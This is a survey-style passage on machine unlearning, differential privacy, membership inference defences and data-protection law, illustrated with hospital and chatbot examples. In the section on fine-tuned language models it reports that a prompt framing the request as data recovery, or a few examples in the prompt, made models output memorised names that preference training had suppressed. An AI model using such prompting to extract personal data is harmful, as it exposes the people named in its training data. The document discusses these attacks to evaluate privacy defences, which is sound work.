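Deep networks do not have a convex loss, so the Newton step can go in the wrong direction. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one remedy, adding a constant to the curvature in every direction, which makes the step shorter and more stable. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle because it has one entry for every pair of weights. That is a million entries for a model with 1,000 weights and 10¹⁸ for a language model with a billion. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their review that the convex methods scale poorly to deep networks. Nobody appears to have certified a deletion from a large language model.

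Work on simpler models has made more progress. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models whose number of weights grows with the data. The noise required is on the order of √(m³/n) after one Newton step and m³/n after two, where m is the number of deleted records and n is the total number of records. For one deletion from 10,000 records, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so a second step greatly reduces the noise. For 20 deletions from 1,000 records, m³/n is 8, and a second step doesn't help.

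Other researchers have asked what a developer must store to make deletion possible. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, relax the definition of unlearning so that it protects only against an attacker who can see what the system has stored, and give an exact method for linear classifiers that works by storing less. But a developer can also store too little. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, showed that different data sets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, the ages 1, 5 and 6 have the same median as 4, 5 and 9, but deleting the 5 leaves medians of 3.5 and 6.5. A developer who keeps only the model and the records to be deleted may therefore need a model that memorises more than usual.

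### When the choice of records gives something away

In the example of the 1,000 patients, the two guarantees hold only if the hospital's choice of the 20 doesn't depend on the data. If a patient's budget can change with their record, the benefit of separate budgets disappears, as Cyffers and Ziani show in a short proof. Suppose a patient has two possible records with a budget of 2 and a third with a budget of 0.1. When two records have different budgets, the stricter one has to apply to any change between them. Changing the first record into the third can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, and the same limit applies to changing the third into the second. Changing the first into the second can then change the probability by a factor of at most e^0.2, so the hospital needs nearly as much noise as if everyone had the strict budget.

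The usual definition avoids this by treating the budgets as fixed, but it protects too little. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, point out that a program that publishes everyone's budget satisfies the definition, because the program never uses the data. In the hospital, that list would show which patients have unusual records.

Chaudhuri and Courtade propose treating a person's record and privacy budget as one pair and limiting how much the result can change when the pair is added or removed. This protects the budget and avoids the collapse, because it compares the data with and without a person rather than datasets containing different versions of that person's record. They give methods for averages, frequencies and linear regression, but not for training deep networks.

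Their definition still doesn't cover budgets based on an audit, because it assumes that adding one patient leaves everyone else's budget unchanged. An audit flags the 34-year-old partly because nobody else resembles her. If a similar patient joined, the 34-year-old might lose her flag, so her budget carries information about other people's records. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest using their leverage score to choose records for individual private training, which would have the same problem.

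Boenisch and colleagues recommend keeping the budgets secret and argue that outsiders can't practically work out a model's privacy level from its answers. Secrecy may be enough in practice, but the proof no longer applies. A safer approach is to fix the rule for assigning budgets before looking at the data, for example by giving every patient under 40 with certain diagnoses the strict budget. The hospital could base the rule on medical knowledge or on an audit of public data. The rule would miss some outliers, who would get the looser guarantee.

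Certified removal has a similar weakness. Its basic proof assumes that the choice of record doesn't depend on the random shift added during training, which isn't true when the hospital picks the record by auditing the finished model. Zhang and colleagues list extensions that allow deletion requests to depend on the model, again for convex losses.

### When protecting some records exposes others

One person's strict budget can raise another person's risk. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in the version of individualised DP-SGD that varies the sampling rate between records. This version keeps the average batch size fixed, so when some records are sampled less often, others must be sampled more often. Each record still meets its own ε at the chosen δ, but the rest of its privacy curve changes. For a record with ε = 8, the largest possible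 gap between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates varied from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on everyone else's budgets.

A developer, or a group of patients acting together, could exploit this. When Kaiser and colleagues kept a target's budget at 32 and lowered everyone else's to 4, about 62% of the targets they tested became easier to identify. They used an extremely small δ (10⁻¹²), partly because it makes the effect easier to measure. The effect should also be weaker when only 2% of the records have strict budgets. Setting budgets by clipping reduced the effect about tenfold, so a developer should prefer that method.

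The onion effect, in which deleting vulnerable records exposes others, is harder to avoid. A record with a very strict privacy budget has almost no influence on the model, so the records it used to shield may become exposed, much as if the hospital had deleted it. Boenisch and colleagues assigned budgets at random, so their experiments don't test this. Certified removal doesn't prevent the effect, since a successful deletion leaves the remaining patients as exposed as full retraining would.

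Individual budgets at least limit how often an attack can identify the other young patient with the 34-year-old's disease. If the looser budget is ε = 2, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify him at most about 7.4% of the time, whatever happens to her record. If it is 20, the formula sets no useful limit. The hospital should therefore choose a looser budget that it would accept for any patient, including outliers its rule misses, and use the strict budget only as extra protection.

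## Comparing the mitigations on the same task and choosing between them

Researchers have mostly tested these mitigations one at a time, with different data, models and attacks, so the results are hard to compare. Two studies each tested several mitigations on a single task, one with classifiers and the other with language models.

### Classifiers

Khalil and colleagues trained classifiers on Purchase-100 and CIFAR-10, first normally and then with several defences. The defences that need the least computation reduce overfitting. A weight penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, and early stopping ends training before the model overfits. Label smoothing trains the model to give less extreme probabilities. They attacked each classifier with two simple membership inference attacks, one using the loss and one using how evenly the model spreads its probabilities.

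| Training method | Purchase-100: accuracy | Attack AUC | Minutes | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Attack AUC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.573 | 20 | 87.9% | 0.603 | 59 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.551 | 3 | 87.9% | 0.602 | 34 |
| Moderate weight penalty | 89.3% | 0.533 | 20 | 91.5% | 0.571 | 60 |
| Moderate penalty and dropout | 87.1% | 0.519 | 25 | 91.8% | 0.560 | 60 |
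| Strong weight penalty | 76.2% | 0.509 | 20 | 59.7% | 0.501 | 60 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.594 | 28 | 86.5% | 0.673 | 59 |
| DP-SGD (ε = 2.38 and 4.95) | 61.2% | 0.504 | 58 | 59.6% | 0.500 | 129 |

DP-SGD made both attacks no better than guessing, but it lowered accuracy by 26 points on Purchase-100 and 28 on CIFAR-10, and training took two to three times as long. The moderate penalty with dropout removed most of the measured leakage on Purchase-100 and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by four points but left an attack AUC of 0.560. Label smoothing made both models easier to attack.

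The strong weight penalty matched DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 in both accuracy and AUC, in half the time. Both models did no better on their training pictures than on new ones, and these two attacks do not work on such models. The low AUC for DP-SGD is therefore due as much to how little the model learned as to the noise. The table shows only one DP-SGD setting per data set, and the newer recipes and public pretraining described earlier would recover some of the accuracy.

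AUC is an average, so it can miss the people who are most exposed. An AUC of 0.519 could mean that the attack is slightly better than guessing on everyone, or that it identifies 3.7% of the training examples with certainty and guesses on the rest. The DP-SGD guarantee rules out the second possibility, because at ε = 2.38 an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 1.1% of the training examples, plus δ. Nothing rules it out for the model with dropout, and Khalil and colleagues leave measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate to future work. Jebreel and Sánchez's LiRA results suggest that measures against overfitting help exposed examples too, but don't protect all of them.

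#### Adjusting the outputs for outliers

The images that still leaked from Khalil and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier were mostly outliers. In one, a red net covered a cat, and the classifier had based its prediction on the net.

One defence for outlier images leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system compares an input's logits (the scores behind the probabilities) with the typical logits of the class the model predicts. It then returns a weighted mixture of the two, in which the typical logits count more the further the input is from the typical case. An outlier's output therefore looks more like that of an ordinary member of its class.

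The adjustment lowered the attack's AUC from 0.560 to 0.538 without lowering accuracy. The attacker's advantage, which is the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, fell from 15.4 points to 7.7. Adjusting all the training and test pictures took less than half a second.

This defence needs the least computation of any in the study and is probably the most fragile. The network has still memorised the pictures, and anyone with the weights can skip the adjustment. An attacker who knows about the adjustment can also apply it to shadow models and run LiRA on the results, which Khalil and colleagues did not try. Aerni and colleagues broke similar unproven defences, such as hiding the model's confidence.

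### Language models fine-tuned on financial and medical text

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared four defences on a problem close to the hospital's. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on documents containing people's names. The names were irrelevant to the tasks, which were to classify synthetic financial documents in seven languages, extract facts from 2,553 German pathology reports, and write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries.

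To test for memorisation, they gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training data and looked at what it wrote next. In a stronger version, they added the first letter of the name. The defences were:

- DP-SGD during fine-tuning, with ε = 2 or ε = 6
- UnDIAL, the unlearning method that lowers the scores of chosen tokens, applied after fine-tuning
- UnDIAL's loss applied during fine-tuning, which they call regularisation
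- preference training (DPO) after fine-tuning, in which the model learns to prefer text with the names masked to the original text

The table shows one run of each. For the financial text, it counts how often the model's most likely continuation was the right name. For the discharge summaries, that almost never happened, so the last two columns count how often the model wrote any name from the data set. The score for the summaries measures how close in meaning the model's plan is to the doctor's, with a maximum of 1.

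| Method | Financial text: accuracy | Right names | Summaries: score | Any name from the data | Same, with first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.1% | 3,402 | 0.52 | 1,940 | 9,638 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 | 0.71 | 1,604 | 11,754 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 66.2% | 3,304 | 0.69 | 1,143 | 17,405 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6 | 74.8% | 3,563 | 0.70 | 161 | 5,624 |
| UnDIAL afterwards | 76.2% | 2,717 | 0.67 | 1,587 | 9,456 |
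| UnDIAL during fine-tuning | 81.1% | 3,297 | 0.68 | 5,388 | 17,102 |
| DPO | 79.2% | 2,616 | 0.71 | 1,163 | 6,298 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. The original model got 3,402 names right without ever having trained on the financial documents. It may have guessed common names, and the synthetic data contain repeated ones such as "John Doe". Ordinary fine-tuning added only about 200. A defence that removed everything learned in fine-tuning would bring the count back to about 3,400, and DP-SGD did roughly that. DPO brought it well below that level, which suggests that it taught the model to avoid writing names in general. That may be useful, but a model that avoids writing names may still have memorised them.

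The counts for the summaries are also noisy. DP-SGD gives a stricter guarantee at ε = 2 than at ε = 6, yet the model trained at ε = 2 produced three times as many names when the researchers supplied the first letter. The UnDIAL figure of 2,717 names on the financial text is doubtful too, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 4,031, which would be worse than no defence.

The defences lowered accuracy on the financial text by 6 to 21 points, but lowered the score on the summaries by at most 0.05. On the pathology reports, the smallest data set, DP-SGD cut the score from 0.86 to 0.55 and UnDIAL cut it to 0.72. No model, with or without a defence, gave a correct name from these reports as its most likely continuation, so the defences had little leakage to prevent.

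#### How much the results vary

Szep and colleagues repeated the discharge-summary experiment with different random seeds. With ordinary fine-tuning, the number of names from the data ranged from 376 to 2,925 over five runs, a bigger difference than between most of the methods. The average was 1,562 for ordinary fine-tuning, 1,631 for UnDIAL, 1,343 for DPO and 327 for DP-SGD. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same seed, DPO lowered the count in every run, by 2% to 56%, while UnDIAL raised it in two of the five.

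DP-SGD gave the most consistent results, ranging from 161 to 450 names, though it had only three runs. This was after Szep and colleagues had found good settings. They call DP-SGD unstable to train because it needed larger batches, higher learning rates and more time to work well.

Szep and colleagues applied the unlearning method UnDIAL to one group of names and tested it on another, so their experiment measured whether suppression spreads to names the developer did not list, not how well UnDIAL removes the listed ones.

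#### Larger models and a combination that failed

The ranking of the methods changed with model size. The table gives the number of names from the discharge summaries, again for one run each and without the first letter.

| Method | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1,940 | 945 | 1,781 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,604 | 4,803 | 5,469 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6 | 161 | 1,043 | 1,177 |
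| UnDIAL | 1,587 | 1,025 | 1,195 |
| DPO | 1,163 | 532 | 18 |

DP-SGD led to the fewest names on the smallest model, and DPO led to the fewest on the largest. Szep and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to preference training and that differential privacy protects larger models less. The second conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because the formal guarantee does not depend on model size and the privately trained model with 8 billion weights produced fewer names than the model it started from.

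The DPO model's 18 names are a hundredth of what the original model produced without having trained on the summaries. The DPO model has therefore probably learned not to write names in this situation, and a different prompt might undo that. When Szep and colleagues gave the smallest model a prompt that presented the request as a data-recovery task, the DPO version produced 45,124 names, almost as many as the original's 45,637. Chen and colleagues also found that a few examples in the prompt brought the details back after DPO.

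Szep and colleagues also tried DPO on top of DP-SGD. The combined model produced 155 names, about the same as DP-SGD alone. But when they sampled 32 continuations per prompt and counted correct names, it produced 107, compared with 91 for DP-SGD alone and 42 for DPO alone. It scored 0.68 on the task, lower than either method alone. They suggest that training with noise first leaves the model less able to learn from the preference step. This was a single run, so a better combination may exist.

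A developer choosing between these methods for a fine-tuned model should give more weight to what each one guarantees than to the counts. DP-SGD's guarantee here covers one document at a time, so it gives little protection to a name that appears in hundreds of documents, such as the name of a doctor who signs every letter.

### The responses side by side

The table draws on all the evidence so far. "None" under guarantee means that a developer has only test results to go on.

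| Response | Guarantee | Who gets it | Accuracy cost | Computing cost | Time to deploy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against overfitting | None | – | Often none, sometimes a gain | About the same as ordinary training | One training run | Outliers still leak |
| Deduplication and scrubbing | None | – | None for deduplication; scrubbed models predict text less well | A few passes over the data | One training run | Near-copies and identifiers that the programs miss |
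| Deletion and full retraining | The deleted records have no influence | People on the list | Small on average, larger for rare cases | One full run per batch of deletions | Hours for a small classifier, weeks or more for a large language model | The onion effect exposes others |
| Sharded training | As for retraining, if requests don't depend on the model | People who ask | Under 2 to nearly 20 points | Part of a run per batch | Quick, but only if in place before training | Large batches affect every shard |
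| Approximate unlearning | Usually none | – | From almost none to collapse | Far below retraining for language models | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Vulnerable points still leak, and suppressed text can return |
| Certified removal | A proven ε and δ | People on the list | Small for a few deletions | One step per deletion | Quick, but only if prepared before training | Proofs cover mainly simple models |
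| DP-SGD | A proven ε and δ | Every record | Large at small ε, most of all for rare groups | Two to three times for small classifiers, far more for large models | A new run and a search for settings | Repeated text and linked records |
| Filtering or adjusting outputs | None | – | Small | Very little | No training needed | No protection once outsiders have the weights |

A developer who has trained a model in the ordinary way can't add sharding or certified removal afterwards. The remaining options are retraining, editing and filtering, and the law affects which of them is acceptable.

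### What the law asks

#### Erasure requests

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that for AI this right covers the training data, and also the model itself unless the model is anonymous. The organisation must respond within a month, but it can take up to two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, as long as it tells the person.

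CNIL names two main ways to respond to requests about a model. Retraining on the corrected data is the more effective, and the organisation can collect requests and retrain periodically. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it can filter the system's outputs, if it shows that the filter works and that users can't get around it. CNIL prefers a general rule, such as blocking personal data of a certain kind, to a list of people who have objected. A filter built from a list changes the outputs about those people and could help an attacker identify them. CNIL treats unlearning as promising research rather than a third way to respond.

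Whether retraining is proportionate depends on the harm to the person and the burden on the organisation. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model trained on real claims outputs details of one claimant's settlement, and the company must in principle find a solution. CNIL adds that an organisation that can refuse a request today may need to answer it differently once unlearning improves.

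#### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set the test for whether a model is anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model is anonymous only if, for each person in its training set, the chance of extracting their personal data is insignificant, both directly from the model and through queries, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

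Average scores are nearly useless as evidence because the opinion's standard applies "for any data subject". Under the opinion, regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so an output filter alone won't make a model anonymous. Whether a model counts as anonymous under the opinion can also depend on whether it is published or only employees can use it.

The opinion lists evidence that regulators can consider, including regularisation, differential privacy, documentation and tests against attacks such as membership inference. It sets no value for ε and no maximum acceptable true-positive rate, and it says that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. An organisation therefore can't be certain in advance that a regulator will accept its claim. CNIL has a project to build a software library for assessing whether a model processes personal data, which could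 make regulators' decisions more predictable.

#### What regulators can order

The EDPB's opinion says that if an organisation trained a model on data it had no legal right to use, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase that part of the data set. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole data set or the model, if this is proportionate. They can take into account alternatives such as retraining, so a developer who can retrain without the disputed data is in a better position than one who can't.

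The opinion mentions unlearning only as an extra safeguard. A developer could let people report that a model reproduces their data, then assess unlearning techniques in response. Such steps can help justify the original use of personal data, but the opinion does not present them as equivalent to erasure.

#### The position in late 2026

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. If the data fail any of these tests, the organisation has to look more closely. Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them, so the same information may be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an outside researcher. The consultation on this draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines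 on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) include limits on memorisation among the measures that can help to justify training on scraped data.

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. This was still a proposal in November, when Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) presented a law professor's paper on the changes it would make. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October, including on people's rights over their data. Jameson's *Mind the gap* (2026) finds these expectations broadly in line with the EU's but different in practical detail and required documentation.

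The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 order required the company to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them. California's privacy law gives residents a right to have their personal information deleted, and a 2024 amendment made clear that this information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Neither the order nor the amendment sets an acceptable level of leakage after a model is edited.

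### A hospital classifier that takes hours to retrain

Suppose the hospital's diagnostic classifier takes two hours to train on 50,000 patients. The hospital's doctors use it, and the hospital wants to offer it to other clinics. The hospital saved every patient's loss during training, and ranking the patients by loss trace puts the 34-year-old near the top.

Retraining takes two hours, so the hospital has no reason to edit the model instead. It should first retrain with a weight penalty and dropout, which add almost nothing to the training time. It can then check whose data is still exposed by running LiRA with 64 shadow models, which takes about five days on one machine.

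Next, the hospital should delete the records at the top of the list that contain errors and keep the genuine rare cases, including the 34-year-old's, to avoid the onion effect.

Which model to use depends on who can query it. Doctors treating these patients can already open their records, so they would learn little from membership inference. They also need the best possible accuracy on rare diseases, so they should get the model with the weight penalty and dropout. For the other clinics, and for anyone who gains access through them, such as the insurer, the hospital should train a second model using DP-SGD with patient-level privacy at ε = 2.

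The hospital has to measure the private model's accuracy on rare diagnoses separately. If the loss is similar to the 26 points on Purchase-100, the hospital should not offer the model to other clinics. Offering the doctors' version instead would expose the patients the audit found. Before giving up on the private model, it is worth starting from a publicly trained network and trying several batch sizes, since each private run takes only about six hours.

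The hospital can easily handle erasure requests for the doctors' model by deleting the records and retraining once a month, within the legal deadline. Monthly releases of the private model would use up its privacy budget. By the bell-curve calculation, twelve releases with ε = 2 each add up to an ε of just over 8 against someone who saves them all. If the regulator accepts that the private model is anonymous, the right to erasure doesn't apply to it, and the hospital can leave it in place until a planned yearly release. If not, the hospital has to add more noise to each release from the start.

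### A large language model with a few erasure requests

Suppose a company runs a chat service on a language model trained on trillions of tokens of web text, and five people ask it to erase their data. The company can ask them for the addresses of the pages that contain their data and for prompts that make the model output it. It then deletes every copy and near-copy of those pages from its training data, so the next model won't train on them.

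It then tests the current model. For each person, it enters the beginning of the deleted text and samples many continuations, in the languages its customers use. Suppose the model outputs nothing about three of the people, but gives the correct career of the fourth, a politician, and the home phone number of the fifth, a private individual.

The company should tell the first three that it used their data in training, that it has deleted the data, and that it can't rule out that the model memorised some of it. It can probably refuse to change the model for the politician, as in CNIL's example, because the information is correct and concerns a public role. If the model instead invented a criminal conviction, the harm would be much greater and the company would have to act.

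The company has to act on the phone number, but retraining from scratch for one number would be disproportionate. It is also too late for sharding or differential privacy. The company should therefore add a filter to the chat service within the month, and the filter should block private phone numbers in general, not just this person's.

The company should also try editing the model as a second barrier in case someone gets around the filter. One option is to apply NPO to the passages containing the number, since it resisted attacks that used only prompts in Chen and colleagues' tests. The company should keep the edit only if the number stays hidden under repeated sampling and the model's other abilities don't degrade. It should not tell the person that the number is gone from the model, since a little further training could bring it back.

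If the company has published the weights, the filter doesn't restrict people who run the model themselves, and anyone can do that further training. The company can release a corrected version and urge users to delete the old one, but it can't recall the copies. For a published model, the useful time to act is before training, when the company can remove duplicates and scrub phone numbers. The next model should also start from fresh weights.
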